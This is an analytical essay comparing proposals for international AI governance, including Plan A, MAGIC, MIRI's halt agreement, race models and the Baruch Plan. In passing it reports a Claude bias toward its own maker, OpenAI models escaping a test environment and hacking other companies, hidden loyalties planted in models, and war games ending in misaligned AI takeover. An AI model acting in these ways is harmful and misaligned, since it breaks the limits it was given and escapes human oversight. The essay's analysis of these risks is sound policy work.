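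This depends on the slowdown. A six-month lead gives a company a commercial advantage today, but if AI were rapidly improving itself, that lead could become impossible to close. Plan A would keep rival developers but remove most of what they could gain by hurrying, whereas MAGIC would make developers safer by removing their rivals.

Kokotajlo's other reason is that outsiders could see what developers put into their systems. He mentions an experiment in which Claude was somewhat more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic, which makes Claude. A bias like that, repeated in millions of conversations about politics, could affect an election. If Anthropic published its training logs, outsiders could look for signs that it had introduced the bias on purpose. Rival companies would be especially keen to look, and a single project would have no rivals.

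Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he doesn't trust auditors to resist pressure or to notice everything. A July 2026 post, *total research transparency would be nice*, compares audits that rely on questions to checking a building's security by asking staff if they know of any unlocked doors.

Kokotajlo claims only that power would be less concentrated with several developers than under the other ways of building superintelligence that his group examined. He doesn't claim that it would be less concentrated than it is today, or that having several developers would be enough to prevent an oligarchy of company heads and presidents.

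### Traced chips and hidden chips

The ceiling would work only if each government knew where the other's chips were. According to Astral Codex Ten, the proposal estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help trace many of the others. The proposal treats the remaining 1.5% as an allowance for cheating, and calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

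Kokotajlo adds an argument that doesn't depend on the exact figure. The traced chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to one, so if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the legal developers could get there much sooner, probably within months. He concludes that anyone who thinks small secret projects are that dangerous should be even more alarmed by the present race.

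The 1.5% figure looks optimistic for the chips that existed in 2025. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled into China by then is 290,000 H100-equivalents. For these to make up no more than 1.5% of the world's chips, the total would have to be over 19 million, about three times what the five American developers Epoch studied were using. But investigators would find many of the smuggled chips, and by 2029, when the deal begins in the story, old chips would be a much smaller share of the total. Kokotajlo's main worry about smuggling is that the Chinese government may not know where these chips are, so it might be unable to prove that it was complying even if it wanted to.

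The monitoring seems affordable. Kokotajlo estimates that the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### Whether two governments would hold the power

Plan A would spread AI development among many companies, but two governments would largely decide how far it could go. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't quite have a vote, and calls including them "a nice gesture". In Kokotajlo's broader version, the United States and China would consult other countries from the start and bring most of the major ones into a consortium within a year or two. He admits that the plan leaves open how much power each member would have.

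A July critique on LessWrong, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), argues that without such rules the plan is only half a deal. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on a model that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators accept this, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents then shout, bargain and threaten until both countries agree to a ban. The critic replies that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way, and would want to know the procedure before putting their economies at each other's mercy. A Plan A author answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure, but that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but Plan A still protects smaller countries less than MacAskill's project, which at least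 has voting rules.

A commenter on the critique objected more generally that governments powerful enough to carry out Plan A could also carry out a version without the parts that protect everyone else, and would usually prefer it. For example, the plan would cap how much compute could serve customers under different privacy rules. According to the critique, the cap would be 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that keep no record of what people type, and 100 billion, a million times as much, for services with no such guarantee. The author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use, and that a consortium including real democracies would be much better than one global dictator. Both points are reasonable, but nothing in the plan would force the two governments to keep the privacy rules.

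Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, made a similar complaint, that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. The authors first listed this as a false description of their plan, then removed it because it was too ambiguous. They say that Plan A has no central planner and would not nationalise anyone. They also argue that the American president can already take control of an AI company or block its models, and that open research would make such abuses easier to see. In the discussion of that reply, one of them accepted that Plan A gives governments a larger role than they have now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse it.

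The AI Futures Project has tested the idea in about ten war games that began with the United States and China already willing to make such a deal. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks these went much better on average than the group's roughly 90 other games. In one of the ten, however, the AI was safe but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The games illustrate outcomes that informed players can imagine, but they don't measure how often those outcomes would happen.

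### Regulators, algorithms and a broken deal

Having several developers in several countries also means several regulators. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. Its model seems a little more capable, but no test proves it. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the president hears about the method, companies in Europe and America have copied it. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than half.

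Kokotajlo also thinks that if Plan A fails, the most likely cause is regulators approving a dangerous system by mistake. This favours a single project, because it is easier to set up one careful regulator than five or six. Publication makes such a mistake worse, since everyone can copy a dangerous method at once. Another commenter wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Kokotajlo was open to this but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

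Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) that companies would keep building data centres throughout the deal. If the deal collapsed, they would have far more compute for a race than if nobody had signed it. Kokotajlo gives the example of developers who are a year from superintelligence in 2029 and only a month from it by 2033.

Plan A's answer is that each side could destroy the other's new data centres. The chips might need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other could seize the site without attacking its rival's home territory. This brought further objections:

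- Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), points out that the host countries are sovereign states with interests of their own. He also argues that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm.
- The author of *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether a dangerous AI breakthrough had happened.
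- Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, asked whether a government would really destroy its rival's chips if it expected to lose its own in return.

Kokotajlo accepted that governments might lose their nerve and let a rival go ahead, but said the world would still have gained several years of slower progress. He called Davidson's alternative, to stop building data centres and let software improve, "very reasonable". He prefers Plan A because governments can destroy a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

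After criticism from Richard Ngo and others, he now thinks the United States should start by regulating its own companies, then invite China to do the same. One possible rule would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He estimates that research and training now use about half, and guesses that the rule would slow progress by between a quarter and a half.

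Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. A halt is the obvious alternative for anyone who finds that risk too high, and Kokotajlo is sympathetic to it.

### MIRI's agreement to stop

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team drafted an agreement for a worldwide halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like MAGIC, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would not exempt a laboratory at the start. The team names joint projects among the main alternatives, which it rejects because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align a superintelligence with human values. The halt would last until somebody does, possibly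 for decades.

Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. Governments would also move the chips in any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A Narrow Path, by contrast, would begin licensing at the computing power of about a hundred H100s.

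The breakout time explains why the limit is so low. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would take five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that required approval, but could not train a forbidden one in a useful time unless algorithms improved.

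MIRI's agreement is also meant to stop algorithms from improving. It would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. The ban addresses the main weakness of compute thresholds, but algorithms would be much harder to police than data centres because a new one can begin as an idea in someone's notebook. The ban is also nearly the opposite of Plan A, in which Kokotajlo wants researchers to publish their methods so that others can spot the danger.

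An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could add other states that have significant power or influence over AI development. The authors want few members so that the council can change the rules quickly. This gives two governments at least as much formal authority as Plan A does, though they would use it to stop frontier development rather than set its pace. The authors accept that the agreement could help authoritarian governments in some ways, but they think the present course is worse. They also accept that the agreement would end the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

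These advocates say the halt would have to include every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China would gain perhaps two years before someone else did. They would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt a project to build superintelligence if necessary.

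This approach allows a joint project only later, as a closely monitored way out of the halt. The delay avoids giving an exemption to people who don't yet know how to use it safely, but it also postpones deciding how the halt would end.

### Whether a halt would last

Kokotajlo's main objection to a halt is that it might not survive a change of president. In two of his group's war games, players restricted compute heavily without opening up research. In both, they had learned little about safety when a new American administration lifted the limits a few years later, and misaligned AI took over. He also worries that a secret project could eventually overtake lawful developers while they were paused. He says he would favour something much closer to a halt if he became convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades.

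One commenter on Plan A proposed making a halt harder to reverse by having governments destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The commenter estimated that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would then take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any. The commenter replied that chips probably wear out after about five years, and that spies would more likely than not discover the project. Both sides were guessing, but the exchange shows how much the case for Plan A depends on expecting a halt to fail.

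MIRI answers the charge of cheating in a separate post about covert projects. It adds that few people have the expertise to develop frontier AI. A secret project would have to recruit some of them despite government efforts to stop it and strong disapproval from their colleagues.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

Governments could start either plan with inspectors, without building a joint laboratory. The campaigner for binding limits who called a "CERN for AI" a distraction on LessWrong wants red lines (things no developer may do) first, then an inspectorate.

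The argument rests on the assumption that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. A laboratory built to catch up with the leading companies would start two or three generations behind them and would not make them any more careful. A laboratory that only tested models would have no power to stop one. The campaigner also doubts that the companies' chief executives would accept a merger, and expects that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would resist.

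Red lines already have some support. In 2024 leading companies promised to define the risks they consider intolerable. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called for an international body modelled on the IAEA, and the head of Anthropic has called for enforced red lines. These are only promises and speeches, but no comparable group of executives has offered to merge.

The campaigner also says that treaties normally come before the institutions that enforce them, citing nuclear weapons as an example. But the IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its inspectors a much larger job, did not open for signature until 1968. Governments could therefore set up an AI inspectorate before agreeing on everything it should enforce.

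One reader had assumed that safety advocates had already moved from CERN to the IAEA as their model, and asked who still needed persuading. The campaigner answered that people who worry about superintelligence mostly discuss inspectors like the IAEA's, while European officials interested in industrial policy discuss a laboratory like CERN and have more money to spend. This answer weakens the charge that the laboratory is a distraction, because an official who wants Europe to depend less on American companies might not spend the same money on inspectors if the laboratory were cancelled.

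Juijn and colleagues would also dispute the claim that research is not the bottleneck, since they want a European laboratory partly to pursue safer designs that companies neglect. Inspectors can already count chips and measure training runs but cannot yet certify that a model is safe, so they could enforce a limit on compute much sooner than a red line based on how a system would behave. A laboratory could help develop the safety tests they lack even if its own models were far behind, provided companies gave it access to theirs.

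## Whether a single developer would lower the risk

Supporters of an exclusive project believe that rivalry makes developers careless, so a developer without rivals would take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this belief into a simple mathematical model. In the model, having fewer developers mostly lowers the risk, but the model leaves out nearly everything that might make a sole developer rush.

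### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

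A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both choose the same s and have an even chance of winning. If one of them then reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, there are two effects:

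- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/µ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is slightly more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/2.

Neither team has a reason to change its safety level when the gain from doing so equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(2e). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(2e), or zero if µ is at least 2e.

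With µ = 1.5 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If they disliked each other less, so that e fell to 0.75, they would choose complete safety. A larger µ also makes them safer, because cutting precautions rarely changes who wins when teams differ a lot in skill.

### More teams and more information

With n teams, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same ε/µ. But the team wins only one time in n, so it bears the extra risk less often. The chance of disaster rises to 1 − µ/(en). The table gives the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for µ = 1.5 and e = 1.

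| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 79% | 81% | 81% |

There are about seven frontier developers now, but nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the last row is not a forecast.

Information increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team could win only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, and it will not do so if letting the leader win is worth at least as much to it, which means s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ. The leader's safety can therefore be no higher than Δ/e. Adding teams tends to narrow the lead, which lowers this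 limit.

Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to gamble. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

People seem to gamble in a similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended much more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their general attitude to risk.

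### What could hurry a monopolist

The formulas apply only to two or more teams. In the model, a team on its own would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they lower a team's chance of winning the race. A real monopolist could not make that choice, since nobody knows how to make a superintelligence completely safe.

A single developer might also have a deadline, or misjudge how safe its system was. If either problem kept its safety at 0.7, the chance of disaster would be 30%, higher than the 25% for two teams without that problem, though in practice those teams might well have it too. A secret rival, or just the suspicion of one, would restart the race.

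Governments could easily impose a deadline on a single developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an official American commission on relations with China, which in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Such a project could leave the United States with a single frontier developer that was still rushing to build AGI.

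*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model in which profit alone is enough to make a monopolist take risks. Each advance earns more money but raises the rate at which a disaster may end all profits. The monopolist continues as long as the proportional gain in profit is larger than that rate. Two rivals never stop earlier than a monopolist would. If each can see at once when the other stops, however, there is a limit to how much further they go. In several versions of the model they stop close to where a monopolist would, so a merger would change little in those cases.

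A single developer would lower the risk most if rivals could not see or trust each other. When two firms are slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms can pause without any government's help while their systems are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but they race once the gap is too large. When developers cannot monitor one another, however, governments would also find it hardest to check that nobody outside the project was cheating.

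### Separate developers under one rule

In most later models, more competitors mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, describe firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise finds that the prospect of a shared catastrophe, however large, does not deter the racers.

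Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can lower the risk, but so can a cautious public project that encourages private firms to slow down. Such a project would add a developer, so even in their model the risk depends on more than the number of developers.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares a race between developers to a common rule on how much compute they may use to make AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its starting figures for three racing developers, 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe, come from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, so its other results are illustrative too.

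| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, with no prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, with a delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

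A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future income (0.25%), π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of what the developers stand to gain (0.5), and κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning that prize (0.075). For three developers the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. For one developer the second term is zero, so the threshold is 0.25%, the same as the common rule applies to all three.

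In Gan's model, a rule that binds separate developers would be as safe as a merger. Someone who prefers the merger needs another reason, for example that governments could check one laboratory more easily than three.

The rule would also nearly halt work on making AI more capable. Developers would spend 0.06% of their compute on it, compared with 50% in the race, and the period would last more than four years longer. With only a 12-month delay, the risk is 47%, not much lower than with two developers racing. Most of the benefit of a single project would therefore depend on its governments accepting years of delay. The benefit is also smaller if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule reduces it to 4%.

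Publication could replace the rule, because if all developers published their findings immediately, none could get ahead. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the same pace, which supports the open research in Plan A. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model learn only how strong their rivals are and cannot copy their work.

### How rivalry affected the companies in 2025 and 2026

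Developers have loosened their safety rules with rivals in mind. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that Anthropic weakened its own policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure, though this account of the company's motives comes from one small news site.

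Precautions also take up resources that a less careful rival could use to get ahead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives an idea of how much.

However, OpenAI paused some training despite competition. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then stopped some of its training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. It also slowed work on its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

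OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These decisions show that a company with about six rivals can pause. But both pauses were short, and the first came after its models had attacked other companies. Its main rival did not join in. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In Gan's model, if one of three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only a little and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

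Company leaders say they would do more if they acted together. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September the four biggest developers, within nine hours of one another, endorsed a slower pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed obstacles including foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

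On 29 September, six AI and chip companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It did not limit the speed of development. By December, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI was proposing shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, arguing that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. A company might want such limits so that it could be careful without falling behind, or to slow its rivals.

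This is decent evidence that rivalry makes developers hold back less often and for less time. It is much weaker evidence that a monopoly would lower the risk, because nobody knows what a single developer would have done after the July escape. It might have stopped for a year, but it might also have found it easier to keep the incident quiet.

Competition can improve safety too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should encourage companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, since customers want products that work. This incentive does not extend to rare catastrophes, because preparing for them gives a company little reliable advantage over competitors. This benefit of competition is therefore not a strong argument against exclusive projects, which are meant to prevent those catastrophes.

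### Forethought's case against one Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and co-authors compare a single Western project with several. They expect a single project to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also reduce it and teams inside a project can still compete.

A single project could ease or worsen the race with China. By combining its companies' compute, the United States might gain a longer lead, which would give it time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project set up to beat China. These objections are serious for the allied projects that Belfield and MacAskill propose, but much less so for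 a project that China had joined.

Hadshar and co-authors think a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more help from government. However, thieves would have more reason to try, and might attack before the defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and co-authors expect centralising to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources and motive to keep trying.

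They worry most about concentration of power. Like Kokotajlo, they point out that a single project would have no rival at home to expose its misconduct. It would probably also work more closely with the American president and have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, whereas several competing companies would have to keep selling good products to survive. The project could license its models to many companies and accept limits on lobbying or buying media, but a government could reverse these policies later.

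Hadshar and co-authors conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, mainly because of the power a single project would hold, but they are very uncertain. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for a second developer.

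Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, and they accept that a higher figure could change the answer. Someone who believes Gan's starting figure of 75% has a much stronger reason to risk concentrating power. Their conclusion also relies on the assumption that regulating the race between Western companies is fairly feasible. That assumption looks optimistic two years later, given a voluntary accord that sets no limit on speed.

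### One point of failure or seven

Suppose that each of seven developers independently has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 13%. A single project could be much riskier than any one company and still be safer overall, as long as its own risk stayed below 13%. But it might indeed be riskier than any one company, because with everyone's compute it could build more capable systems sooner.

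However, a monopoly's mistake could affect everything at once. If every hospital, bank and army used versions of one model, they would share any flaw its developer had missed. With several developers, a rival might notice the flaw, and some customers would have another system to fall back on. This is a strong objection to a project that sells its models widely, but a weaker one to a sealed laboratory like MAGIC, which would release only results it had checked.

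Rival developers also provide less protection against mistakes than it seems. Developers who use similar data and methods will probably make some of the same mistakes, and, as Brundage pointed out, they rarely test one another's models. A single project could pay a separate internal team to look for faults, but that team would answer to the same leaders as everyone else.

Safety research involves a similar trade-off. A merger would bring the companies' safety staff together and give them access to all the best models, but they might then settle on one approach that turned out to be wrong. MAGIC's fallback of several coordinated laboratories would reduce that danger. Companies could also share safety research without merging, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes. In Gan's model, though, extra safety work helps much less while the race continues.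 If three racing developers raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only from 75% to 54%, partly because they also race faster. With the same share under a common rule, the risk is 4%.

Theft is the single failure that would harm a single project most. A thief today can target the least secure of several developers but gains only a little, because open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. An exclusive project would be harder to steal from, but if outsiders were years behind, its weights would be worth far more. A government that stole them could start a rival frontier programme at once.

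## Whether a joint project could be agreed and its power checked

Even if a single developer would be safer, governments would have to agree to create one, and the countries with the strongest AI industries would have the most to hand over. Governments negotiated over a similar plan for atomic energy in 1946 but failed to agree, and AI negotiators would face several of the same disputes.

### The Baruch Plan

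Early in 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, how countries could control atomic energy together. The committee's advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They concluded that a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors would not work. A country that makes fuel for power stations has already done much of the work for a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every mine and plant for a switch to making weapons. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers as inspectors, and inspectors who did no research of their own might fail to recognise a new way to make a bomb.

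Lilienthal's group proposed an international Atomic Development Authority instead. It would own or manage the world's uranium and thorium and have the sole right to do dangerous work, such as making bomb material. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as producing medical isotopes. In today's terms, this was an exclusive project. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once and still have their own.

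President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and Baruch made it tougher. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the control system was working.

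Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet territory and run part of Soviet industry, while the United States kept the world's only atomic bombs and could count on most votes at the United Nations. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

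Acheson thought the demand about vetoes was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be close to war whatever the voting rules. The order of steps was the harder problem, since each side wanted the other to give something up first. Even a better order might not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already building a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote.

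### The same disputes over AI

Supporters of a joint AI project also disagree about the veto. A Narrow Path would keep vetoes for major states because this makes agreement easier. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has no formal veto, but the United States could block major decisions with its 52% of the vote. These decisions include enforcement, on which Baruch wanted to abolish the veto.

The order of steps would also matter, because a freeze keeps the leader in front. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped training on the same day, the United States would keep that lead and most of the world's compute while they negotiated over a joint laboratory. China would have reason to ask for access to American models first, and the United States to ask for inspections first.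 Still, a seven-month lead is much less frightening than a monopoly on the atomic bomb, and nobody negotiating over AI can reasonably believe they have plenty of time to hold out for better terms. American negotiators believed that about the bomb because General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up.

Two other differences make AI harder. Spreading the atomic plants across countries would have helped because a government that seized one would still have needed time to make a bomb, but a government that seized a data centre holding a finished model could use the model that day. Also, the dangerous technology belonged to governments in 1946, whereas companies own today's frontier models. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the American president might not need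 to nationalise those companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce supplies for national defence, and directing enough chips to a government project could leave nobody else able to train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Hausenloy and colleagues prefer to compare MAGIC to a more successful agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol is evidence that nearly every country can join a ban. But manufacturers could switch to substitutes, and no government expected those chemicals to bring it military dominance. Finke adds that ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, so countries could spend years on research before restricting anything.

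### If the project succeeds

If governments did agree and every other developer stopped, the project would have the only frontier systems, and the governments responsible for controlling it would be using older ones. Finke warns that a successful global project could become powerful in comparison with any single state that signed. The likely consequences of success therefore give governments a reason not to agree.

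Most international organisations have little money and no soldiers, so states control them quite easily. A member that dislikes the World Health Organization can stop funding it. A project that could sell the work of millions of AI systems would not need its members' contributions for long. If those systems were also better than any government's at hacking, persuasion and designing weapons, members might no longer be able to enforce a vote against the project's leaders.

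In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined how a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country. People who want to seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could do their jobs instead. A leader could replace staff with systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model before armies and ministries adopted it, and the model might pass that loyalty on to successors it helped build. A small group could also keep the most dangerous abilities to itself, so that no one else could match them.

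An exclusive project would create that last condition on purpose, and its secrecy would make the hidden loyalty more likely to go unnoticed. At MAGIC, scientists would know only their own part of the work and could go to prison for leaking, so someone who suspected that the director was training a private copy would have trouble confirming it or telling anyone.

On the other hand, a multinational project would have more people watching it than a company does. MacAskill argues that each country in a coalition would demand checks because it feared the others. He also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. This is a good argument for decisions that need the agreement of most of the founders, but it hardly applies to the ordinary decisions in his own design, which the American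 government could make alone.

The danger also depends on how quickly AI improves. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists several things that could follow the first AGI. One possibility is that little changes, because progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. Under an exclusive project, however, competitors would have stopped trying to catch up.

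### Votes, vetoes and exits

The rules that might prevent a seizure of power are the least developed part of these proposals. The table compares four of them.

| | MAGIC | GUARD | MacAskill's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | No rule | The inspectorate's executive board; the plan's summary has no separate rule for GUARD | Countries, in proportion to their equity | Nobody; the American government decides after consulting allies |
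| Who can veto | No rule | Permanent members of the board | On major decisions, the United States or any four founders | The American government |
| Who holds the models | The consortium, at a sealed site | GUARD | The project, with parts of the key in nine countries | The partnership, on computers in the United States |
| Who can stop work | The consortium itself, which must stop if it cannot prove safety | Presumably the board | The leader of any founding country, with a switch | The American government |
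| How a member leaves | No rule | No rule in the summary | No clause, but new terms within five years of AGI or in 2045 | It takes away its money, chips or scientists |

The MAGIC paper gives no voting rule, although MAGIC is the most ambitious of the projects that would admit every country. A reader cannot tell whether Singapore could outvote the United States, or whether either could dismiss the director. A government could not seriously consider joining without a constitution, though Hausenloy and colleagues did not set out to write one.

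MacAskill's rules are the most detailed, but the draft treaty omits the strongest of them. It divides the data centres between countries, while the shutdown switches and the divided key appear only in the accompanying proposal. Under the treaty as written, half the project's compute would be on American soil, and a government that signed would have no technical means of stopping it.

Voting rules also affect how fast a body can respond to danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal for a halt, lets each member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. One country could therefore stop the others from lowering a limit that better algorithms had made unsafe. *Article III*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, has a faster procedure, in which the council seeks consensus for 24 hours and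 then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. But if the United States and China were the only members, as they would be at first under MIRI's draft, a majority would still require both.

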